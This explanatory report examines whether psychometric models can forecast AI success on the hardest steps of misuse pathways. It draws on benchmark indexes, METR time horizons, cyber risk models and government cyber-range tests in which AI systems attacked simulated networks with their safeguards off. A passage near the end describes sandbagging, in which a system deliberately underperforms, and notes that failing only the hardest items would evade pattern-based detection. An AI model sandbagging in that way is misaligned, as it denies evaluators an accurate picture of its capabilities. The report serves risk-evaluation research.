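# Can psychometric models estimate AI success on the few hardest steps of catastrophic misuse?

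## How item-response and factor models turn test results into predictions

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for scoring exams. An item-response model uses a record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. These estimates are then used to calculate the chance that a particular test-taker would get a particular question right. Factor models, which are related but older, represent scores on different tests as the result of a few shared abilities, which would explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. AI researchers now use both kinds of model to summarise how AI systems perform on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks that developers use to compare their systems.

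It is much less clear whether these models can help with catastrophic misuse, where someone uses an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale. Suppose a developer has tested a new system on several thousand ordinary items, such as exam questions and programming tasks, and marked each one as solved or failed. The developer's safety staff think a malicious user would probably get stuck at one step that normally takes a specialist, and they want to know how likely the system is to complete it. No item in the test set resembles that step. They do have an ability score, computed from the thousands of answers, with a small margin of error.

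### From a table of results to a curve

Item-response and factor models start from a table with one row per AI system and one column per test item. Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes a textbook on AI measurement, calls it the response matrix. Each cell holds a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, or the fraction of successes if the evaluators ran the item several times. Many cells are empty because nobody runs every system on every item. Predicting a missing result is easier when other systems have tried the item, but the safety staff are asking about an item that no system has tried.

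The workhorse for this table is the two-parameter curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of success, θ (theta) is the system's ability, and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a system has an even chance of success. The item's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Rearranging the equation gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b). The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is measured in logits. Ability is also measured in logits when a is 1.

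This example uses three invented items and a system with an ability of 1. The last column shows how a successor with an ability of 2 would do.

| Item | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | a(θ − b) at θ = 1 | Chance at θ = 1 | Chance at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | −1 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 95% |
| Well matched | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Very hard | 5 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% |

The successor gains 38 percentage points on the well-matched item and only about three on the very hard one. But its relative gain is largest on the very hard item, where its chance of success more than doubles. Someone who looks only at average scores would miss that increase.

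If ability and difficulty stay fixed, raising the very hard item's discrimination, a, from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the first system's chance of success from 12% to 0.25%, a nearly fifty-fold drop. The same change would have no effect on the well-matched item, because there a multiplies a gap of zero between ability and difficulty.

Nobody observes abilities, difficulties or discriminations directly, so a fitting program searches for the values that make the observed table of results most probable. It assumes that, for a system of a given ability, success on one item doesn't change the probability of success on another. The scale's zero point and unit are conventions. The program can't estimate the difficulty or discrimination of an item that no system has attempted, so for such an item the staff's ability score, however precise, supplies only one of the three numbers that the curve needs.

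One common variant, the Rasch or one-parameter model, sets a to 1 for every item, so that items differ only in difficulty. Another adds a guessing parameter, which sets a minimum probability of success, about 0.25 for a question with four options, because even a very weak system will sometimes pick the right one. A third adds a slip parameter, which allows for failures on items that the test-taker has the skills to solve. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes this parameter for a related model of skill mastery.

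The choice between the Rasch and two-parameter models matters for predicting success on the expert step. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, the ratio of two systems' odds of success in the Rasch model is the same on every item, whatever the item's difficulty. If that held for the expert step, the staff could compare systems' odds without knowing how hard the step is. A system two units above its predecessor would have about seven times the predecessor's odds. If items differ in discrimination, the ratio depends on the item's own discrimination, a, which is unknown for an untried step. Ability scores also mean something different in the two-parameter model. Jo and Wilson point out that two systems with the same accuracy can receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discriminations.

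### The factor model

A factor model starts from scores instead of single successes and failures. In its simplest form, with every score measured from its average:

score = loading × shared ability + specific part

A test's loading measures how strongly its score varies with the ability that all the tests share. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on standardised scores, the model implies a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between them. The specific part of a score is what is unique to that test, including noise, and the shared ability does not help predict it.

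The exponent in an item-response model, a(θ − b), multiplies out to aθ − ab, which is a loading times an ability, plus a constant, as in a factor model. An item-response model puts that straight line inside an S-shaped curve to keep the chance of success between 0 and 1. Both kinds of model can include several abilities. In Jo and Wilson's version, each item has a separate loading on each ability, so one item can depend heavily on programming and hardly at all on chemistry. With a single ability, however, the two-parameter curve has no term for the specific part, so it cannot distinguish a system that is unusually good at one item from one that got lucky.

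### Three uses in AI evaluation

The most direct application fits a curve to every item. Its main attraction is that it can measure a system's ability with few items. After each answer, the evaluator re-estimates that ability and picks the most informative next item, usually one that the system could plausibly pass or fail. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 172 systems on 22 benchmarks in which this procedure recovered full benchmark scores to within 2% using between 1% and 18% of the items. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark of 4,985 items, about 31 well-chosen items were enough for a reliability of 95%, while 50 random ones were not. Items that a system will almost certainly fail reveal little about its ability, so an efficient test includes few of them, which matters when evaluating dangerous steps.

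Item-level fits also expose broken questions. Stronger systems should do better on every sound item, so an item where they do worse may be faulty. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that human experts confirmed as invalid up to 42 of the 50 items that this sort of check ranked most suspicious in a benchmark. The faults included wrong answer keys and graders that rejected "$7.00" where the key had "7". When every system fails an item, the item may therefore be very hard, or its answer key may be wrong.

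Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The definition in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability (the index itself), D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. These are ability, difficulty and discrimination under other letters. Epoch estimates them together, reports a 90% interval around each system's index, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Two systems need never have taken the same benchmark. It is enough that a chain of other systems and benchmarks connects them.

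Slopes differ a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch puts WeirdML and ARC-AGI at the same difficulty, 145.4, but with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A system at 140 has an expected score of 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a system at 150 has expected scores of 59% and 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The index describes a benchmark's overall score, which limits its use for a single step. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) interpret the slope as a sign of how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. An expected score of 20% may therefore mean that a system always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. The scale is also coarse at the bottom, because Epoch clips scores to between 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting. A system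 that solves nothing is treated as if it had solved one task in a thousand.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, takes a different route to difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and used the human time as the measure of how hard each task is. For every AI system they then fitted

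P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a skilled person needs, and h and β are numbers estimated for the system. At t = h the chance is one half, and h is the system's 50% time horizon. In general, a time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes with a stated probability. It does not measure how long the system itself works, which is usually much less. Note that the slope here belongs to the system, whereas in the two-parameter curve it belongs to the item.

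METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 system, and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 1, which gives the system roughly a 9% chance of success on a ten-hour task. In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public systems' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

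The two-parameter curve needs a difficulty value that can only be estimated from AI attempts. With METR's curve, a specialist could instead estimate how many hours the expert step takes, and the safety staff could read off the AI's probability of success. Human time is a fairly good guide to AI success on METR's own tasks. In the 2025 study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates.

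Task difficulty for AI does not rise at a constant rate with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using an item-response model in which the relationship between human time and difficulty was estimated from the data. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose close to linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

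Even among tasks of equal length, a model's success rate varies greatly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore largely reflects the mix of tasks, and the chance of success on a single named step could easily be close to 0 or close to 1. METR adds that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

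### What the models do well

These concerns apply to one step. The models work well within the calibrated range, the part of the ability scale where evaluators have observed enough items and systems to estimate the curves. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* reports that both Rasch and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well, although their inventors designed them for human examinees. It also cites a result in which 50 adaptively chosen questions matched the decision accuracy of thousands.

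Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the table. The ranking of systems they derived from these scores broadly agrees with users' experience. Their fitted curves explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Those percentages somewhat overstate how well the method predicts, because they describe scores used in the fit. In a stricter test, the researchers related estimated capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the systems and predicted the rest, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62. Pooling many tests into one ability estimate clearly improves prediction, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures what a system can do.

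METR's checks suggest that simple versions of these models predict well. When METR held out whole families of similar tasks and predicted results on them from the other tasks, a curve with one common slope for all systems did best of the dozen or so options it tried. The time-horizon estimates remain uncertain, often by a factor of two in either direction.

Nearly all of these successes concern totals, rankings or averages, where errors on individual items can cancel. If ten items on a 1,000-item benchmark bore on misuse, a forecast that got only those ten wrong, all in the same direction, would miss the total by one percentage point and still count as accurate to within 2%. Truong and colleagues regard filling gaps in a partly completed table of results as largely solved, but predicting the difficulty of an item that nobody has taken as only emerging. They report that such prediction works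 for reading comprehension and factual multiple-choice questions but remains untested for multi-step reasoning and interactive tasks.

### Three senses of a "tail" task

People often say the expert step in a case like this lies "in the tail" of what evaluators measure. The phrase conflates three properties that can occur separately, and each causes a different problem for the curve.

If a task is rarely tested, its column in the table is empty or nearly so, and there is no basis for estimating its difficulty or discrimination. The task may still be easy. For example, no benchmark may include converting files from a forgotten office program, but a current system might do it on the first attempt. Running the task would supply the missing data.

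Success on a narrowly specialised task depends little on θ, the ability the other items share, and heavily on a skill particular to that task. Ten thousand more answers to ordinary items would therefore shrink the margin of error on θ but barely improve the forecast for the specialised task. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the same gap for highly specialised systems, which may receive a low index score despite being very capable within their domain.

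A task can also be rarely solved, which means its difficulty is high relative to the systems that have tried it. Such a task may still be attempted often. METR runs its suite on many systems, for example, and GPT-5 failed a third of the near-horizon tasks in it every time. When every attempt at a task fails, the results show that its difficulty is high but not how high. The forecast then depends on the far end of the curve, where the discrimination distorted predictions so much in the worked example.

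By assumption, the step that worries the safety staff is rarely tested. It may well be specialised, since people train for years to do it. AI systems may also rarely solve it, but that claim needs separate evidence. If the staff assign a low probability of success to the step only because no benchmark contains anything like it, they are treating missing results as failures.

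## How a few steps can decide the probability of a whole misuse pathway

A misuse pathway is the sequence of steps that a malicious actor must complete to cause a given harm. Causing harm on a very large scale takes a series of steps, and failing at any of them can end the attempt. This is why one expert step should worry the safety staff so much, even though their new system may do well at almost everything a malicious user would ask of it.

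### The chain model

If every step is necessary, the probability of completing the pathway is a product:

P(pathway) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | all earlier steps)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the chance of success for someone who has already got that far.

In an invented pathway of ten steps, an actor using the AI system has a 0.95 chance of success at each of the first eight steps, but only 0.05 at the ninth and 0.02 at the tenth. The actor gets through all eight easy steps about 66% of the time. Multiplying by 0.05 and 0.02 gives a probability of about 0.0007 for the whole pathway, or one success in roughly 1,500 attempts. The table compares two ways the system could improve.

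| Change to the system | Average success per step | Pathway probability | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Eight easy steps become certain | 80.7% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| The 0.02 step rises to 0.2 | 78.5% | 0.66% | 10 |

The first improvement raises the average score by four percentage points and the second by only two, but the second raises the pathway's probability of success far more. The average also misleads about the level of risk. Someone who knew only that the actor succeeded at 76.7% of steps, and assumed that all ten were equally hard, would put the pathway's probability of success at 7%, about a hundred times too high.

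The two hard steps are bottleneck steps, which are so unlikely to succeed that they largely determine the probability of the whole pathway. Any relative error in estimating one of them changes the pathway estimate by the same factor. If the staff put the 0.02 step at 0.2, their estimate for the pathway is ten times too high, and if they also put the 0.05 step at 0.5, it is a hundred times too high. Easy steps can't be overestimated by as much, because a step with a true probability of 0.95 can be put no higher than 1.

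The same thing happens on the ability scale. If the staff misjudge a(θ − b), the exponent in the two-parameter curve, by 2.3 logits, they would estimate the chance of success on a step as 0.66 or 0.995 when it is really 0.95, depending on the direction of the mistake. For the 0.02 step, they would estimate 0.002 or 0.17.

Each step's probability in the chain is conditional on passing the earlier steps. Testing each step separately measures its unconditional probability, which may differ. If separate tests gave 0.05 and 0.02 for the two hard steps and the steps were independent, an actor would pass both with probability 0.001. If both depend on the same rare skill, anyone who passes the first is much more likely to pass the second, and the joint probability could be as high as 0.02, twenty times higher. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity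 Risks Due to AI Misuse* that an attacker who has found a working method at one stage may reuse it at a later one. Dependence can also lower the joint probability, since an attacker who leaves traces early on may find the later steps harder.

### Retries, other routes and bought skills

So far we have assumed that the actor has one attempt, one route and no source of skill except the AI system. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, in which case a step that looks like a bottleneck may not be one.

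Retrying makes the biggest difference. With fifty independent tries at a step that has a 0.02 chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 64%. In the example, that would raise the pathway's probability from 0.07% to about 2%, and the 0.05 step would become the main obstacle.

The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. A 2% success rate could also mean that the system reliably handles 2% of the situations in which the step comes up and lacks the skill for the rest. GPT-5 similarly failed every time on a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon. Fifty tries don't help an actor who needs a skill the system lacks. A single pass over many tasks can't distinguish these two cases, so evaluators have to run the same task repeatedly.

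To retry, the actor must also be able to tell that an attempt has failed, have the resources to try again and avoid getting caught in the meantime. These conditions are easy to meet for a calculation that anyone can check on a laptop, and much harder for a step that uses up scarce materials. But many actors may try. If each attempt has a 0.0007 probability of success, a thousand independent attempts would give close to an even chance of at least one success.

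Alternative routes weaken a bottleneck in a different way. If either of two independent methods is enough, and the actor can try both, the chance of getting past the step is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

With chances of 0.02 and 0.10, this gives about 0.12, so the easier method largely determines the result. Evaluators who tested only the harder method would underestimate the overall chance by a factor of about six. Murray and colleagues distinguish this case from one where the actor can attempt only one method. An actor who knows which method is better then has a chance of 0.10, and one who picks at random has a chance of 0.06.

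Some actors won't need the system's help at the hard step. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's skills and resources to a ladder that reaches part of the way up to it. States, criminal organisations and laboratories already have many of the skills and resources they need, so the same AI system can add very different amounts of risk depending on who uses it. If the actor in the example hires a specialist who succeeds at the 0.02 step 95% of the time, the pathway's probability rises to about 3%, and the system's score on that step no longer matters. Such a market already exists in cybercrime, where some groups sell stolen access to others who carry out the rest of the attack.

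The last objection is that a pathway may have no bottleneck. Suppose an unaided actor has a 0.5 chance of success at each of ten steps. The chance of completing all ten is about 0.001. If ordinary help raises the chance at every step to 0.8, the overall chance rises to 0.107, which is 110 times higher, although each step improves only by a factor of 1.6. Average accuracy would be a reasonable guide to danger in this case. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring this kind of gain directly, as the ratio of what people achieve with an AI system to what they achieve without it. If a step is impossible without help, the ratio is infinite, however small the chance with help. They treat that result as a warning of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny.

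These objections change which probability to use for each step in the chain model, but they don't overturn the model. The staff need the chance that a particular actor gets past the step by any available means, over all the attempts the actor can make. A step is a bottleneck only if that probability is still low. Whether catastrophic pathways contain such steps is an empirical question.

### Risk models of AI-assisted cybercrime

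SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has published several attempts to quantify chains like this. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that estimating small, specific steps is more rigorous than guessing at the whole chain, and that it may expose a key bottleneck at which people without AI help almost always fail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) later described the method in general terms.

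In the most developed application, Murray and colleagues built risk models for nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For the probability of success, they used the chain model. They took the steps from a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives and assumed that each step either succeeds or fails, and that the attacker needs all of them. The models count retries by the same actor as additional attempts and can include alternative methods within a step, but they don't include alternative paths through the whole attack.

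Benchmark results inform the individual factors. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, which consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They ranked the 40 tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and described a system by the hardest task it could complete. They then asked experts how likely an attacker who had succeeded at the previous step would be to succeed at the next one, using a system that could complete a given task and all the easier ones.

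This is a cruder version of the ability scale, with a handful of levels and no curve. It assumes that every system solves tasks in the same order, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true. They had no benchmark for some steps, including those that involve deceiving people, so they assumed that performance on the available tasks gives some indication of performance on those steps.

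Nearly everything after that relies on judgment. Murray and colleagues state that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to an increase in any of the risk factors. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Even that scenario, with ten risk factors and five benchmark tasks, required up to 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a written reason. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask about factors with a baseline probability of 85% or more. The chain model justifies this shortcut, because making such a step certain to succeed raises the product of the probabilities by at most 18%.

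For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI system prompted to answer as five different experts. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. If that means percentage points, a gap of six would turn a 2% chance into 8%. The human experts expected far larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large, so the choice between human and simulated experts could affect the result as much as a large error on a bottleneck step.

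Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 raised total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute these decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would cause friction. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

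The researchers found that none of the four main factors dominated the increase in risk, and that the steps that contributed most varied from scenario to scenario. This seems to count against the importance of bottlenecks, but the analysis only divides up the change that AI causes. A very hard step that AI doesn't make any easier would receive no share of that change, even if it were the main thing keeping the pathway's probability low. The researchers also favoured attacks that have been common in the past, so the steps are mostly ones that criminals already manage fairly often. A catastrophic pathway that nobody has completed could look quite different. In their written reasons, the simulated experts often mentioned narrow bottlenecks that would open up much greater capabilities once a system got past them, but these are an AI system's opinions, not observations.

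Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a method that depends less on experts: run controlled trials with human participants on some AI systems, fit a regression of the measured gain on benchmark scores, and use it to forecast the gain from later systems. Their proposed formula is a weighted sum of the scores, so a high score on one benchmark can make up for a low score on another. This is a poor fit for a chain of steps, whose probabilities multiply, because an actor who excels at nine steps still fails if they can't do the tenth. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that results on the safe substitute tasks used in such trials may not carry over to the dangerous ones.

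### Results from simulated networks

Evaluators can measure multi-step success directly, at least in cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI systems, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and directs an AI system to attack them without human help. In most of the ranges, the builders arranged the weaknesses into a chain that starts after the attacker has gained access to the network.

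The best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first system to finish, in three runs out of ten. Its average was only about 40% higher than Opus 4.6's, but for an attacker who needed the final step, successes rose from zero to three.

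These figures are weak evidence that a few hard steps were responsible. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each run stopped at its first failure, an average of 16 completed steps would imply a 95% chance of success per step. About one run in five would then reach the end, and all ten runs would fall short about 9% of the time.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections and failed to complete the range, although the industrial part calls for more specialised knowledge and might be expected to be the bottleneck. The institute therefore learned little about the model's industrial skills. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in three runs out of ten and The Last Ones in six.

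The UK AI Security Institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra systems succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts and the typical time and cost.

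| System | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol is not a weak system, since it came close to finishing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

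A model can't complete a whole chain more often than it gets past any necessary step, so a high success rate on the chain also implies a success rate at least as high on each of those steps. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as about 74%. Under the test's conditions, its chance of getting past each necessary step, including any retries within a run, was therefore probably at least that high. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less informative, because the model could have been stuck at a single step or slightly too unreliable at many. The institute also notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions.

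The test left out several things a real attacker would have to deal with. The institute had switched off the systems' cyber safeguards, so nobody had to get around them. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, had no real users or cloud services, lacked recent software updates and ran with one of its standard protections turned off.

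A misconfiguration also let the systems reach internal parts of the network without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute considers this equivalent to starting with a foothold inside and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

In the chain model, the results are estimates of a conditional probability, the chance of success for an attacker who has an unrestricted AI system, is already partly inside and faces no active defenders. To get the probability of the whole pathway, one would have to multiply by the chance of obtaining such a system, getting in and avoiding or surviving a response. The institute measured none of these here, nor how much a skilled human directing the system would help. It describes the results as "a floor, not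 a ceiling" for what the systems can do.

The most striking result, the jump from no successes to success every time, has two possible explanations. GPT-6 Astra may have acquired a skill that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked, which removed a bottleneck. The institute's observations offer some support for this, since both Astra systems formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which no system had done in the institute's earlier ranges. Alternatively, Astra may have been more reliable across many steps, with no single bottleneck. A system that succeeds at each of twenty steps 80% of the time has a 1% chance of completing the chain, while one that succeeds 98% of the time has a 67% chance. The published totals don't show which explanation is right. The Decoder similarly notes that the institute's earlier tests couldn't show whether a system failed because it lacked cyber skills or because it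 couldn't keep up its planning over a long attack.

Trend forecasts hadn't prepared the institute for this. In November 2025 it estimated that AI systems' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). Newer systems then outpaced the projections again. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

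Results on other tests wouldn't have answered the question either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on different cyber tasks. On multi-step scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, a gain of about 1.4 logits. With a discrimination of 1, that gain would raise a 5% chance to 17%, still far from success in every run. On separate challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems, success rose from 14% to 63% at the easiest level and from 17% to 39% at the level labelled "Hard". Neither system solved any challenges at the top level, "Elite".

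## Too few hard items and too few capable systems

The safety staff's ability score had a small margin of error because it was based on thousands of answers. But the margin also depends on how hard the questions were. Two AI systems failed all of Irregular's "Elite" challenges, so the results couldn't show which system was better. Items that every system passes can't show this either.

### How much one item reveals about ability

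In the two-parameter curve, the chance of success P rises by aP(1 − P) for each unit of ability, at least for small changes. This is the signal an evaluator hopes to detect. The noise is the luck in a single pass-or-fail result, which has a variance of P(1 − P). Squaring the signal and dividing by the variance gives the item's information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information from all items. The true ability should lie within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time.

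P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25, when the system has an even chance of success, and shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. Suppose a test has 200 items, all with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Its precision depends heavily on who takes it:

| System's ability | Chance of success per item | Expected failures in 200 items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 0.14 |
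| 4 | 98.2% | 3.6 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.5 | 1.42 |

The standard error is ten times larger for the strongest system than for the weakest. The evaluator would need about 20,000 items of the same kind to reduce the strongest system's error to 0.14. For this system, a single item of difficulty 6 provides about as much information as a hundred items of difficulty 0.

Suppose the staff want to predict how the strongest system would do on an item of difficulty 8. The curve gives a 12% chance of success. Allowing for the standard error of 1.42, the 95% range runs from roughly 1% to 69%. This range assumes that the staff know the item's difficulty and discrimination exactly, but they don't know these for an untried step.

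The standard error understates the problem, because its formula works poorly when failures are this rare. A system with an ability of 6 has about a 61% chance of getting all 200 items right. If it does, no finite ability fits best, since a higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable. With one failure the best estimate is 5.3, and with two it is 4.6. The estimate for a very strong system can therefore depend on whether it missed one easy question or one answer key was wrong.

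More discriminating items give more information only when their difficulty is close to the system's ability. Because a is squared in the formula, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1 when both match the system's ability. When both items' difficulties are four units from that ability, the more discriminating item gives about 13 times less, because its curve has already flattened out. This helps explain a common complaint about leaderboards, that they separate the top systems poorly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, list this as one reason to doubt that benchmarks reflect what those systems can do.

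### Items that no system solves

When every system fails an item, the item has no finite best-fitting difficulty, just as a system with a perfect score has no finite best-fitting ability. Suppose ten systems, each with an ability of 2, all fail an item with a discrimination of 1. If the item's difficulty were 5, the chance of ten failures would be 62%. It would be 98% at a difficulty of 8 and 99.95% at 12. The fit keeps improving as the difficulty rises, so a program searching for the best fit will keep raising its estimate. The results can only make low difficulties implausible, in this case those below about 3.

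One solution is to add a prior, an assumption made in advance about which difficulties are likely. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero. The best estimate of the unsolved item's difficulty is about 2.9 if the curve's standard deviation is 1, and about 4.9 if it is 3. A new system with an ability of 3 would then have a slightly better than even chance of success under the first prior and a 13% chance under the second. The ten failures are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of prior.

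The other option is to drop the item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study of eight safety benchmarks. They removed items that had no responses or on which every system had the same result, which reduced the total from 5,255 to 5,067. This was reasonable for comparing systems, and some of the removed items were probably too easy rather than too hard. It would be a bad idea for the safety staff, because the unsolved items in their bank may be the ones most like the expert step, and without them the bank would look as though it covered everything.

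The staff could also estimate a system's success rate without the curve, by testing it on tasks drawn independently from the kind they care about. If it attempts ten such tasks and fails them all, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a system with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time. In the invented ten-step pathway, replacing the 0.02 at the hardest step with 0.26 would make the whole pathway 13 times as likely to succeed.

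An item can also go unsolved for reasons other than difficulty. The system, or a filter around it, may refuse the task, and some evaluators record that as a failure. The system may also be sandbagging, deliberately performing below its ability. Item-response models offer a partial check because they give the probability of a whole pattern of answers. A system that fails easy items while passing hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score looks normal.

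Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this check by instructing systems to be extra cautious on only some of the items. It caught at least 80% of these cases, with a threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary systems by mistake. A system that failed only the hardest items would be much harder to catch, because its pattern of results would look just like that of an honest system at the limit of its ability.

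### METR's supply of long tasks

METR has repeatedly faced this shortage because the systems it tests keep completing its hardest tasks. In early 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a skilled person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. This greatly narrowed the interval around the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor, and its interval was as wide as the one for Opus 4.5 had been before the new tasks were added. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figures for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

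| System | Tasks of 8+ hours in the suite | 50% time horizon | Interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above the estimate than below it. Many shorter tasks showed that the system was at least fairly good, but few tasks were hard enough to show where its ability ran out. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, which left only five to mark its upper limit. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally and thought it had become very hard to distinguish levels of capability in that range.

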